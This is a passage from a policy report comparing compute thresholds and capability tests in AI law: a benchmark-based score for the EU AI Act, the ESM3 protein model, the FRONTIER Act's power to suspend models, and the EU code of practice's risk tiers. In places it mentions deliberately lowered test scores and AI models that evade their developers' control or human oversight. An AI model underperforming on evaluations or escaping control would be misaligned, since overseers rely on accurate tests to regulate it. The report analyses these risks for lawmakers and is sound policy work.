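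- MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with ten possible answers to each question
- GPQA-diamond, questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH level 5, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark
- HumanEval, a set of programming problems
- a subset of SWE-Bench-verified, which tests a model as a programming agent
- a subset of MLE-Bench, which tests it as a machine-learning engineer

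Benchmarks in the basket should be widely accepted, publicly available, and runnable for about $1,000 and three days of one person's time. They should still distinguish between the best models. Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated once the top three models are within one percentage point of the maximum score.

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. The regulator first puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its spread. It then calculates the weights from a table of many models and can apply them to any new model. With four of the benchmarks and 33 models, the weights were:

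| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

The formula multiplies each of the four results, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, by its weight, adds the products and subtracts 5.25. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model for illustration, so its score of 0.99 became the threshold. Nine of the 33 models reached it, including GPT-4o. The table shows some of the results.

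| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

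Among these models, Llama 3.1 405B used more than the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations but scored below GPT-4o, while Qwen2.5-72B used less and scored above it. If the Commission had adopted this score, with GPT-4o as the reference model, Llama's provider could have used the result in a rebuttal, and the Commission could have considered designating Qwen.

### How far the score can be trusted

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested whether the models' ranking would stay similar if the data changed. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

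| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors of 2.5 percentage points in the benchmark results | 0.97 |
| Random errors of 5 percentage points | 0.91 |
| One of the four benchmarks removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

These figures are high. A tau of 0.91 means that about 96% of pairs of models stay in the same order. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider the method robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the tests preliminary.

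A legal threshold needs more than a stable ranking, because each model has to be placed on the correct side of it. With the formula above, independent errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark would typically shift a model's score by about 0.13. Qwen2.5-72B is 0.12 above the threshold and Mistral Large is 0.05 below it. If the threshold stayed fixed, errors of that size would put Qwen below it about one time in five and Mistral Large above it about one time in three. The method can separate o3-mini from Llama 3.1 405B with confidence, but models near the threshold would need repeated tests or a margin of error.

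The data also contain obvious faults, which is understandable in what Hobbhahn and colleagues call a proof of concept. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept running out of space before it could submit an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, scores 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview, which is almost certainly an error or a badly estimated missing value. The main component explained 69% of the variation between models, so a single score loses a good deal of information. The four benchmarks had nearly equal weights after normalisation, between 0.23 and 0.26, so a plain average would probably give similar results. The proposal includes a simplified version of this kind, which would be easier to explain to providers.

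The Act's definition also limits the score to measuring general ability compared with other models. The score would identify a model that is well behind the leaders, but not one with a narrow dangerous skill.

### Early exit and dishonest results

Requiring every provider to run all six benchmarks would waste money on weak models, so under the proposal providers test in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further testing. The remaining models are tested on GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5, with illustrative minimums of 40% and 45%. Only those that do well enough go on to the other benchmarks, which include the expensive agent tests.

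The first step would exempt 19 of the 33 models from further testing. The second would exempt another three if a low score on either benchmark were enough, leaving 11 to take the full set. Those 11 include all nine models that reached GPT-4o's score. In this small sample, stopping early would avoid two-thirds of the expensive tests without missing any model that the full score would catch.

But it makes a bad test more consequential. DeepSeek-R1 would drop out at the first step because of the faulty run, and nobody would test it again. A provider could also deliberately produce a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore prescribe exactly how to run each benchmark, forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower the score, and use the regulator's own result if it is substantially higher. The regulator could also keep some questions secret. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern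 for reputation to discourage deliberately low scores, since providers advertise their models with the same benchmarks. That concern would be weaker if a company could submit its results to the regulator in confidence.

### How the benchmarks have aged

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months, and their own example illustrates the need. They set the GPT-4o threshold using data from February 2025, but by July they already considered o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference model. They also thought that HumanEval might no longer distinguish between frontier models and that MMLU-Pro might be close to saturation.

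Under the formula, a model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score 4.90, and o3-mini had already scored 3.11. MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond accounted for about nine-tenths of the remaining gap, because o3-mini was so close to the maximum in mathematics and programming. Even in early 2025, the mathematics and programming tests could add almost nothing to a stronger model's score, and they are unlikely to separate the leading models of late 2026. On a six-monthly schedule, three updates would have been due by then.

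The Commission could give such a score legal force through a delegated act, which adjusts details of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. Article 51 provides for delegated acts that change the thresholds or add benchmarks and indicators.

A benchmark could then become a second ground for presuming high-impact capabilities. The provider of a model like Qwen2.5-72B would have to notify the Commission because of the model's score, and would have to rebut the presumption. Providers would then bear the burden of proof on both sides of the compute threshold. This would also mean testing models below the threshold, where an early exit would be most useful.

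### A higher threshold and the ESM3 case

In their JRC study of compute thresholds, Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of capability. They acknowledge that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of about 77 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2026, and about 24 above 10^26. The JRC recommendation therefore points to a threshold of around 10^26 or slightly higher.

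Such a change would end the presumption for roughly 50 models. Most are probably well behind the frontier, and their providers might have successfully rebutted the presumption anyway, so the higher threshold would save them and the Commission a good deal of work. But the Commission would no longer be notified of these models automatically. If a few were unusually efficient and matched the leading models, it would have to notice this itself and designate them. Designation would become the main safeguard against missed models, whereas now it mostly supplements the presumption.

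ESM3, a model for designing proteins, shows a limit of that safeguard. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and it predicts the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including the design of a pathogen and its use as a weapon. The paper bases this on a reading of the model's documentation, without experiments, and cites researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real danger.

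They give ESM3's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, too little for the presumption at either 10^25 or 10^26. They attribute this figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download, but this is probably a mistake. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token (a small unit of training data), which gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for the 771 billion tokens they report. The 1.07 × 10^24 figure better fits the 98-billion-parameter version, which users can reach only through the company's filtered service. If the figure does belong to that version, the free version is also well below the 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models.

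Qureshi and colleagues find some support in the Act for designating ESM3. The annex names biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, and a recital on systemic risks mentions lower barriers to developing weapons. But the Commission can designate only a general-purpose model, and ESM3 does not generate human language, images or video. The guidelines also give a model of physical systems as an example of one too narrow to be general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way.

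Under the guidelines, an exceptionally general model can still count as general-purpose even if it fails the indicator, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission could argue that designing proteins, predicting their structure and identifying their function are distinct tasks, and that a model can be general within biology. A provider could reply that these are all protein modelling, and that such a broad reading would cover almost any specialised scientific model.

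Qureshi and colleagues would prefer the Commission to designate ESM3 on the broad reading and revise the guidelines to match. They also consider amending the Act to allow designation of models that are not general-purpose, which would be more robust but much slower. Designation would do little about already downloaded copies of the free version, though it could affect later versions.

Raising or lowering the compute threshold would make no difference to ESM3. Designation can work as a safeguard for an efficient language model that already counts as general-purpose. The Commission would have to change its interpretation of which models count as general-purpose before it could designate a specialised biological model.

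### What had happened by December 2026

The threshold is still 10^25. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and that the Commission would brief member states in September. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months.

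The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and added new prohibitions (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The AI Act Service Desk's version of Article 51, which incorporates changes up to that date, still has the original compute threshold, with no amendment marked.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Around then, the scientific panel that can issue alerts had 60 members and had held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The first formal requests for information followed on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European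 Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither set concerned whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a designation, an accepted rebuttal, a delegated act changing the test, or revised guidelines. No public case therefore shows how much evidence the Commission would require to exempt a model above the threshold or to designate one below it. Rebuttals could have happened privately, since they involve confidential details of unreleased models.

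## What happens when a law requires both?

Few drafters have written a rule that requires a model to meet both a compute test and a capability test. US bills often add a second condition to a compute threshold, but it is usually the developer's revenue or spending, or the cost of training, as in the final version of SB 1047. The EU's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models also has a second condition, but it concerns the kind of output a model produces. The clearest US examples of a rule requiring both tests are a definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order and the power to halt dangerous models under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026.

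### Why a size test is not a capability test

A company's revenue depends on its customers and prices, so it doesn't change when one of its models gains the ability to break into computers. Drafters use financial tests because a rich company can afford auditors and lawyers, while a small one may not be able to.

Adding a capability test to a compute threshold changes the proportion of covered models that are dangerous, whereas adding a revenue condition may only reduce the number covered. In the earlier example with 200 models, the compute threshold alone covers 34, of which 16 are dangerous and 18 harmless. If the law also applies only to developers above a certain revenue, and half the developers in each group qualify, it covers 8 dangerous and 9 harmless models, which is half as many in the same proportions.

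| Condition added to the compute threshold | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 18 | 47% |
| Revenue, unrelated to danger | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| Revenue, loosely related to danger | 14 | 12 | 54% |
| Capability test | 12 | 1 | 93% |

The third row is probably the most realistic for revenue, since the richest developers tend to build the most capable models. But they do so largely by using more compute, which the law already measures, so revenue adds little information about danger.

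### The definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a class of "dual-use foundation models". A model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in many contexts. It also had to perform very well, or be easy to modify to perform very well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model with such a capability met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using it.

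The order measured size in parameters, but a model with more parameters can take less compute to train. By the earlier rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Training one with 30 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23. The first uses four times as much compute, but only the second has enough parameters to meet the definition.

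The order also required companies to report planned training runs, and a company can't test a model before training it. The Commerce Department was to set technical conditions for these reports. Until it did, compute alone determined which models companies had to report. They had to report models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models.

The definition and the interim rule could cover different models. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and having dangerous hacking abilities, would have met the definition, but its developer would not have had to report it. The largest version of ESM3, the protein model discussed in the previous section, was probably above the biological threshold, although it is too specialised for most definitions of a general model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had set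 final conditions, so the capability half of the definition never determined who had to report.

### How a developer enters the FRONTIER Act

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would create federal duties for developers of frontier models and let the government suspend a model in an emergency. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the bill. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training.

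A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training such a model. Two higher tiers depend on money, counted over the previous 36 months across the company and its affiliates.

| Tier | Condition besides compute | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly outside audit, register with the government |
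| Very large frontier developer | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months |

None of these conditions concerns what a model can do. A very large developer has to hire an evaluator even if all its models are harmless, and unlike under the EU AI Act, it can't rebut its classification.

The sponsors' earlier draft, published in June, relied more heavily on revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes it as placing binding requirements on developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company funded by investors could have trained a very large model without meeting the revenue test. The July bill gives some duties to every developer above the 10^26 compute threshold, whatever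 its revenue.

Part of the gap remains. Suppose a company has spent $3 billion on AI in three years and earned $20 million. It counts only as a frontier developer, because a large developer must meet both the spending and earnings thresholds. Its report on a new model must include any risk assessments it carried out under its safety framework, but the bill requires only large developers to have a framework. The company might truthfully have no assessments to report, so the financial thresholds affect who looks for dangerous capabilities.

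### The power to suspend a model

Section 8 is the part of the bill that truly requires both triggers. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model only if the model exceeds 10^26 operations and the Secretary finds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

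- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

An imminent-risk condition is harder to meet than a capability test. A model might be able to design a pathogen and still present no imminent risk because its developer keeps it in a secure laboratory or has effective safeguards. An order to halt a model may apply only while certain safeguards are missing, and it must describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. Executive Order 14110 disregarded safeguards, which made sense for a definition that identified models worth watching. But a law that allows a model to be halted has to account for them, or a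 developer could fix the problem and still be unable to release the model.

The bill does not require the Secretary to test the model. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the Commerce Department must apply them before the Secretary makes a finding, but publishing them is optional. Evidence could also come from an incident or an outside evaluator. This flexibility makes it harder for a developer to avoid the rule by arranging a low test score, but it also makes the outcome harder to predict.

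The Secretary may issue a provisional emergency order on a preliminary determination rather than a full finding, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. Suppose the developer receives such an order on 1 March. It has until 11 March to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer waits until the last day, the Secretary must rule by 10 April, and the provisional order expires on 15 April. The Secretary then has those last few days to make the written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

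The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office presents the written finding as the basis of the power and the provisional order as a step that can come before the finding. So for the first 45 days, the capability requirement can rest on a much weaker judgement than it does later. A developer usually can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaces it. A court can then overturn the final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

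The bill's wording leaves some doubt about whether the government could suspend a model still in training. A company counts as a frontier developer from the start of the run, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a run will use 2 × 10^26 operations, and the model shows alarming skills a quarter of the way through, at 5 × 10^25. The developer could argue that there is no frontier model yet to suspend. The government could reply that the bill expressly covers development, which would mean little if the power to suspend began only when most training was over.

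### A dangerous model below the line

Section 8 would not cover Kestrel, the invented model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, even if it were the most dangerous hacking model in the world. This would be true even if a very large developer owned it, because the power applies only to frontier models and Kestrel is not one. A narrow biological model trained with more than 10^26 operations might also not be covered if it was not designed for general output.

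The bill makes an exception for models related to one that the Secretary has already suspended. Unless the suspension order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the suspended model, including compressed ones. It also covers any model developed later and trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. A small model distilled from a suspended one can therefore fall under the order, however little compute its own training used.

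But the order binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would probably not bind an unrelated company that distils the same teacher from public outputs. The exception also doesn't cover a student finished before the order, or a model like Kestrel that is dangerous because its developer found a more efficient way to train.

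Federal officials could try other powers against Kestrel, such as the export controls that cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026. The government kept those controls in place until 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Section 8 would be the only way for officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but that limit on officials doesn't cover models below the compute threshold. If officials used another power against a small model, its developer would not have the hearing and time limits that the bill gives to larger models, because the compute condition keeps small models out of Section 8.

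State law would have a gap too. The bill would prevent states from placing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. For this purpose, it defines AI developers broadly, with no compute threshold. Read literally, the clause would prevent a state from requiring Kestrel's developer to publish the results of its hacking tests, although the federal bill would not require this either. Rep. Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at closely related state laws such as California's SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26. The drafters may not have had smaller models in mind, and they could solve the problem by applying the same threshold to the clause.

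### A threshold that can only go up

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years. The official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

This fits badly with the standard the official must apply. The bill requires thresholds that account for "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" and cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and no others. As training becomes more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a dangerous capability, so meeting the standard would require a lower threshold, which the official would have no power to set.

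The official could still give the clause effect by treating progress in training methods as a reason to refuse an increase, and cheaper hardware as a reason to grant one, since falling prices bring more harmless models above the threshold. Under this reading, more efficient training can slow the threshold's rise, but only Congress could lower it.

Drafters may have wanted to stop an official from extending the bill to thousands of small companies. That worry is reasonable, because violating an emergency order can cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation can lead to up to ten years in prison. But Congress could allow officials to lower thresholds within limits. It could set a minimum, such as 10^25, and apply the procedure the bill already requires for increases, which includes public comment and a delay of at least 180 days before the change takes effect.

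A one-way compute threshold is a particular problem when a law requires both triggers, because better testing can't bring back under the law the dangerous models that fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a plan for federal regulation, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*. The paper describes the models it covers as those capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, but its proposed entry test uses only compute and money. The test applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

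In October, Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale the FRONTIER Act sets. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary from November, relies on the June paper to describe which developers are covered. The comparison below does the same, so the first two rows of its last column may not match the draft exactly.

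| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Money | None for basic duties or suspension | Over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending a year |
| Main sources of the risk | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, other serious crimes, loss of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Who can suspend a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
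| Role of the court | Reviews a final order for legality and arbitrariness | Decides every question itself |

If the draft keeps the June entry test, its power to suspend also requires a large model and a serious danger, plus a rich developer. Neither proposal would then cover every case the other does. The draft would reach Kestrel if a company earning $2 billion a year had trained it, which the FRONTIER Act would not. But it would miss a dangerous model of 2 × 10^26 operations from a company that earned $10 million and spent $600 million a year, which the FRONTIER Act would reach.

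The draft's standard of proof is harder to meet. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft has no matching instruction to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge who knew little about AI might demand proof that nobody could provide before an attack.

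A court can also protect a company from an official who wants to punish it. Anthropic has reason to want that protection after the June export controls. Hashim thinks the draft shows a company protecting itself from a capricious executive, and concludes that the draft arguably makes it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, and Reuters quotes him as calling the proposal "pretty reasonable", although weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

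The draft may change, as *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that the company would revise it. The promised revision concerns the part that overrides state law, which Anthropic's head of federal affairs called "not precise enough", according to Hashim. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

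Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been negotiating another bill, but there appears to be no public text to compare. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a duty of care under which the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test products. The negotiators were discussing what role federal courts should have if the government wanted to block a model. These details don't show whether compute, capability, company size or some combination would trigger the duties.

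Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

### What the compute condition adds to a severe power

Suspending a model can cut off its users and cost its developer a great deal of money, so a law should avoid exposing harmless models to suspension. In the 200-model example, an "either" rule would expose about 26 harmless models, and a "both" rule about one. This is a strong argument against using an "either" rule for suspension. It is a weaker argument for the compute condition, because a law could instead let the Secretary suspend any model after a proper finding, whatever its size.

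The benefit of adding a compute condition depends on how often the finding would be wrong. The hacking test in the example detects 75% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A finding of imminent catastrophe might be much stricter, detecting only 50% of dangerous models and wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent.

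| Rule | Dangerous models found, of 20 | Harmless models caught, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking test alone | 15 | 9 |
| Hacking test and compute | 12 | 1 |
| Strict finding alone | 10 | 1 |
| Strict finding and compute | 8 | About 0.1 |

Adding a compute condition to the hacking test exempts 8 harmless models but misses 3 additional dangerous ones. Adding it to the strict finding exempts about one harmless model and misses 2 additional dangerous ones. In each case, the compute condition misses a fifth of the dangerous models that the other condition would have caught. It contributes less when a finding is harder to make, because a strict finding leaves few false alarms to remove.

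Defenders can answer that misuse of power is deliberate, unlike a random testing error. An official who wanted to harm a company could write a dishonest finding, but a court can check the operation count. A clear threshold also assures universities, small firms and most developers of downloadable models that no emergency order under Section 8 can stop their work. But it does not protect the leading companies, whose models exceed it. They depend on the written reasons, the hearing, the time limits and the courts, and Congress could extend all of these protections to smaller developers.

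A better defence of the compute condition is that a new dangerous capability will often appear first in a very large model, because compute still explains most of the performance of the best models. Section 8 could then stop or restrict that model while others prepared, for example by repairing software it could attack. Smaller models may gain the same skill months later, when defences have improved. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the leading downloadable model trailed the best closed ones by six or seven months.

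This works only if society uses the delay to build defences and can finish them in time. Repairing software may take weeks, while preparing for a new biological weapon could take years. A capability that depends on specialised data, as in biology, may also appear first in a small model. In those cases, a law that requires both triggers misses the model before anyone has released it for download, which is when a suspension would be most useful.

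Congress could keep the reporting threshold at 10^26 and set a lower one for suspension, perhaps 10^25. Most developers between the two thresholds would notice no difference, because they would have nothing to file and would face an order only if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. But the government would know very little about their models. Even above 10^26, only the evaluators of very large developers must refer an imminent risk to the Secretary, and they have 72 hours to do so. Below 10^26, the Secretary would have to rely on public test results, voluntary warnings and incidents that had already happened. A lower suspension threshold would therefore work much better with some light reporting or screening below 10^26.

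## How do tiered schemes scale duties by evaluation results?

A tiered scheme requires developers above a compute threshold to test their models, and a power to suspend dangerous models works better when that testing is already under way. The most detailed example is the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed looser versions. In all of these, lawmakers set the compute threshold and developers write the capability tiers that apply above it.

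### Who follows the EU code

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The chapter has no entry test of its own, and most such models enter that class through the EU AI Act's presumption at 10^25 operations. The experts who led the drafting had about 5 to 15 providers in mind and had doubts about the 10^25 threshold, according to a statement in *AI Act Documents* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website.

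Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta was not on the list, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Some of the 21 have no model in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission lets such companies choose whether to sign the safety chapter.

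### Tests during training

Each signatory writes a framework that describes its tests, its risk tiers and the safeguards for each tier. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. The developer in the earlier example, which notifies in January and trains from March to July, would therefore have to define its tiers by February, before it had any test results.

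During training and after release, the provider runs light evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in the framework. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or the tools the model can use. A provider might test a model at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its planned training compute, and again before connecting it to a web browser. If a light test gives a worrying result, the provider tests more thoroughly or starts a full risk assessment.

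Compute can also set the schedule for testing models that the law already covers. Company policies used to rely more heavily on compute for this purpose. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for them after every twofold increase. The code allows a wider range of triggers.

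### Tiers and the decision to release

Every provider must define tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be one the model has not reached. In its framework, the provider also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

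The provider fully assesses the model at least once before release. The tests should draw out as much of the model's ability as the people likely to misuse it could. Under the code, 20 working days counts as enough time for most tests. Outside evaluators must also test the model, with some exceptions. The provider then compares the results with its tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

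A provider can release a model in a high tier, but only once it judges the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high, it can add safeguards and assess the risk again. It must leave a safety margin, because a test may have missed some of the model's ability, the model may improve later, and users may get around the safeguards. For example, if the tier boundary is 60 points on a hacking test, the provider could apply the higher tier's safeguards from 50 points.

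Companies already compared test results with capability thresholds. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that the code also makes them decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that this stops providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release, although they still choose how much risk to accept. In a sample framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the provider first compares its risk assessment with the tiers, then checks whether its safeguards are strong enough for the measured risk, and finally adds a margin.

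### Models no riskier than an earlier one

A provider has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the code came out. The provider must know the reference model well, and there must be no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would make it riskier.

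For such a model, the provider does not have to:

- have outside evaluators test it for that risk before release
- give outside evaluators free access to it after release
- update its report to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk identified
- publish a summary of that report

The provider still has to assess the model's risks, report to the AI Office before release and track serious incidents. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or take on the full duties.

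These rules suit a cheaper version of a model that the provider has already assessed. They could also let scores drift upward over successive models, because a similarly safe model that has gone through its own assessment could apparently serve as the next reference. If each of ten successive models scored one point higher than the last, the tenth would score ten points above the original, even though each step looked minor. The AI Office could object, because each report has to justify the comparison, but the code does not expressly require a comparison with the original model.

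The benchmarks also need to measure the right skills. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the code. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned its reliability. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. Two models with equal scores on these benchmarks could therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to control. The code asks for state-of-the-art benchmarks relevant to each risk, so a provider should not be able to rely on general tests like these. However, there may be few good benchmarks for loss of control.

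A separate exemption removes the duty to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little. As downloadable models improve, more models qualify for the exemption.

| Step | What decides it | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the class | Mostly compute above 10^25 | EU lawmakers and the Commission |
| When to run light tests | Trigger points, which may include compute | The provider |
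| The model's tier | Evaluation results | The provider |
| Release | Remaining risk, with safeguards and a margin | The provider, which must justify it to the AI Office |
| Reduced duties | Benchmark results and a comparison of the models | The code, applied by the provider |

Once a model is in the class, its exact compute has no fixed effect on its duties. A harmless model trained with 10^27 operations can have lighter duties than a dangerous one trained with 2 × 10^25.

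### The three state laws

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a safety framework.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so a single one is enough. Unlike the EU code, SB 53 does not require the thresholds to be measurable, and it does not expressly forbid release when the risk is unacceptable.

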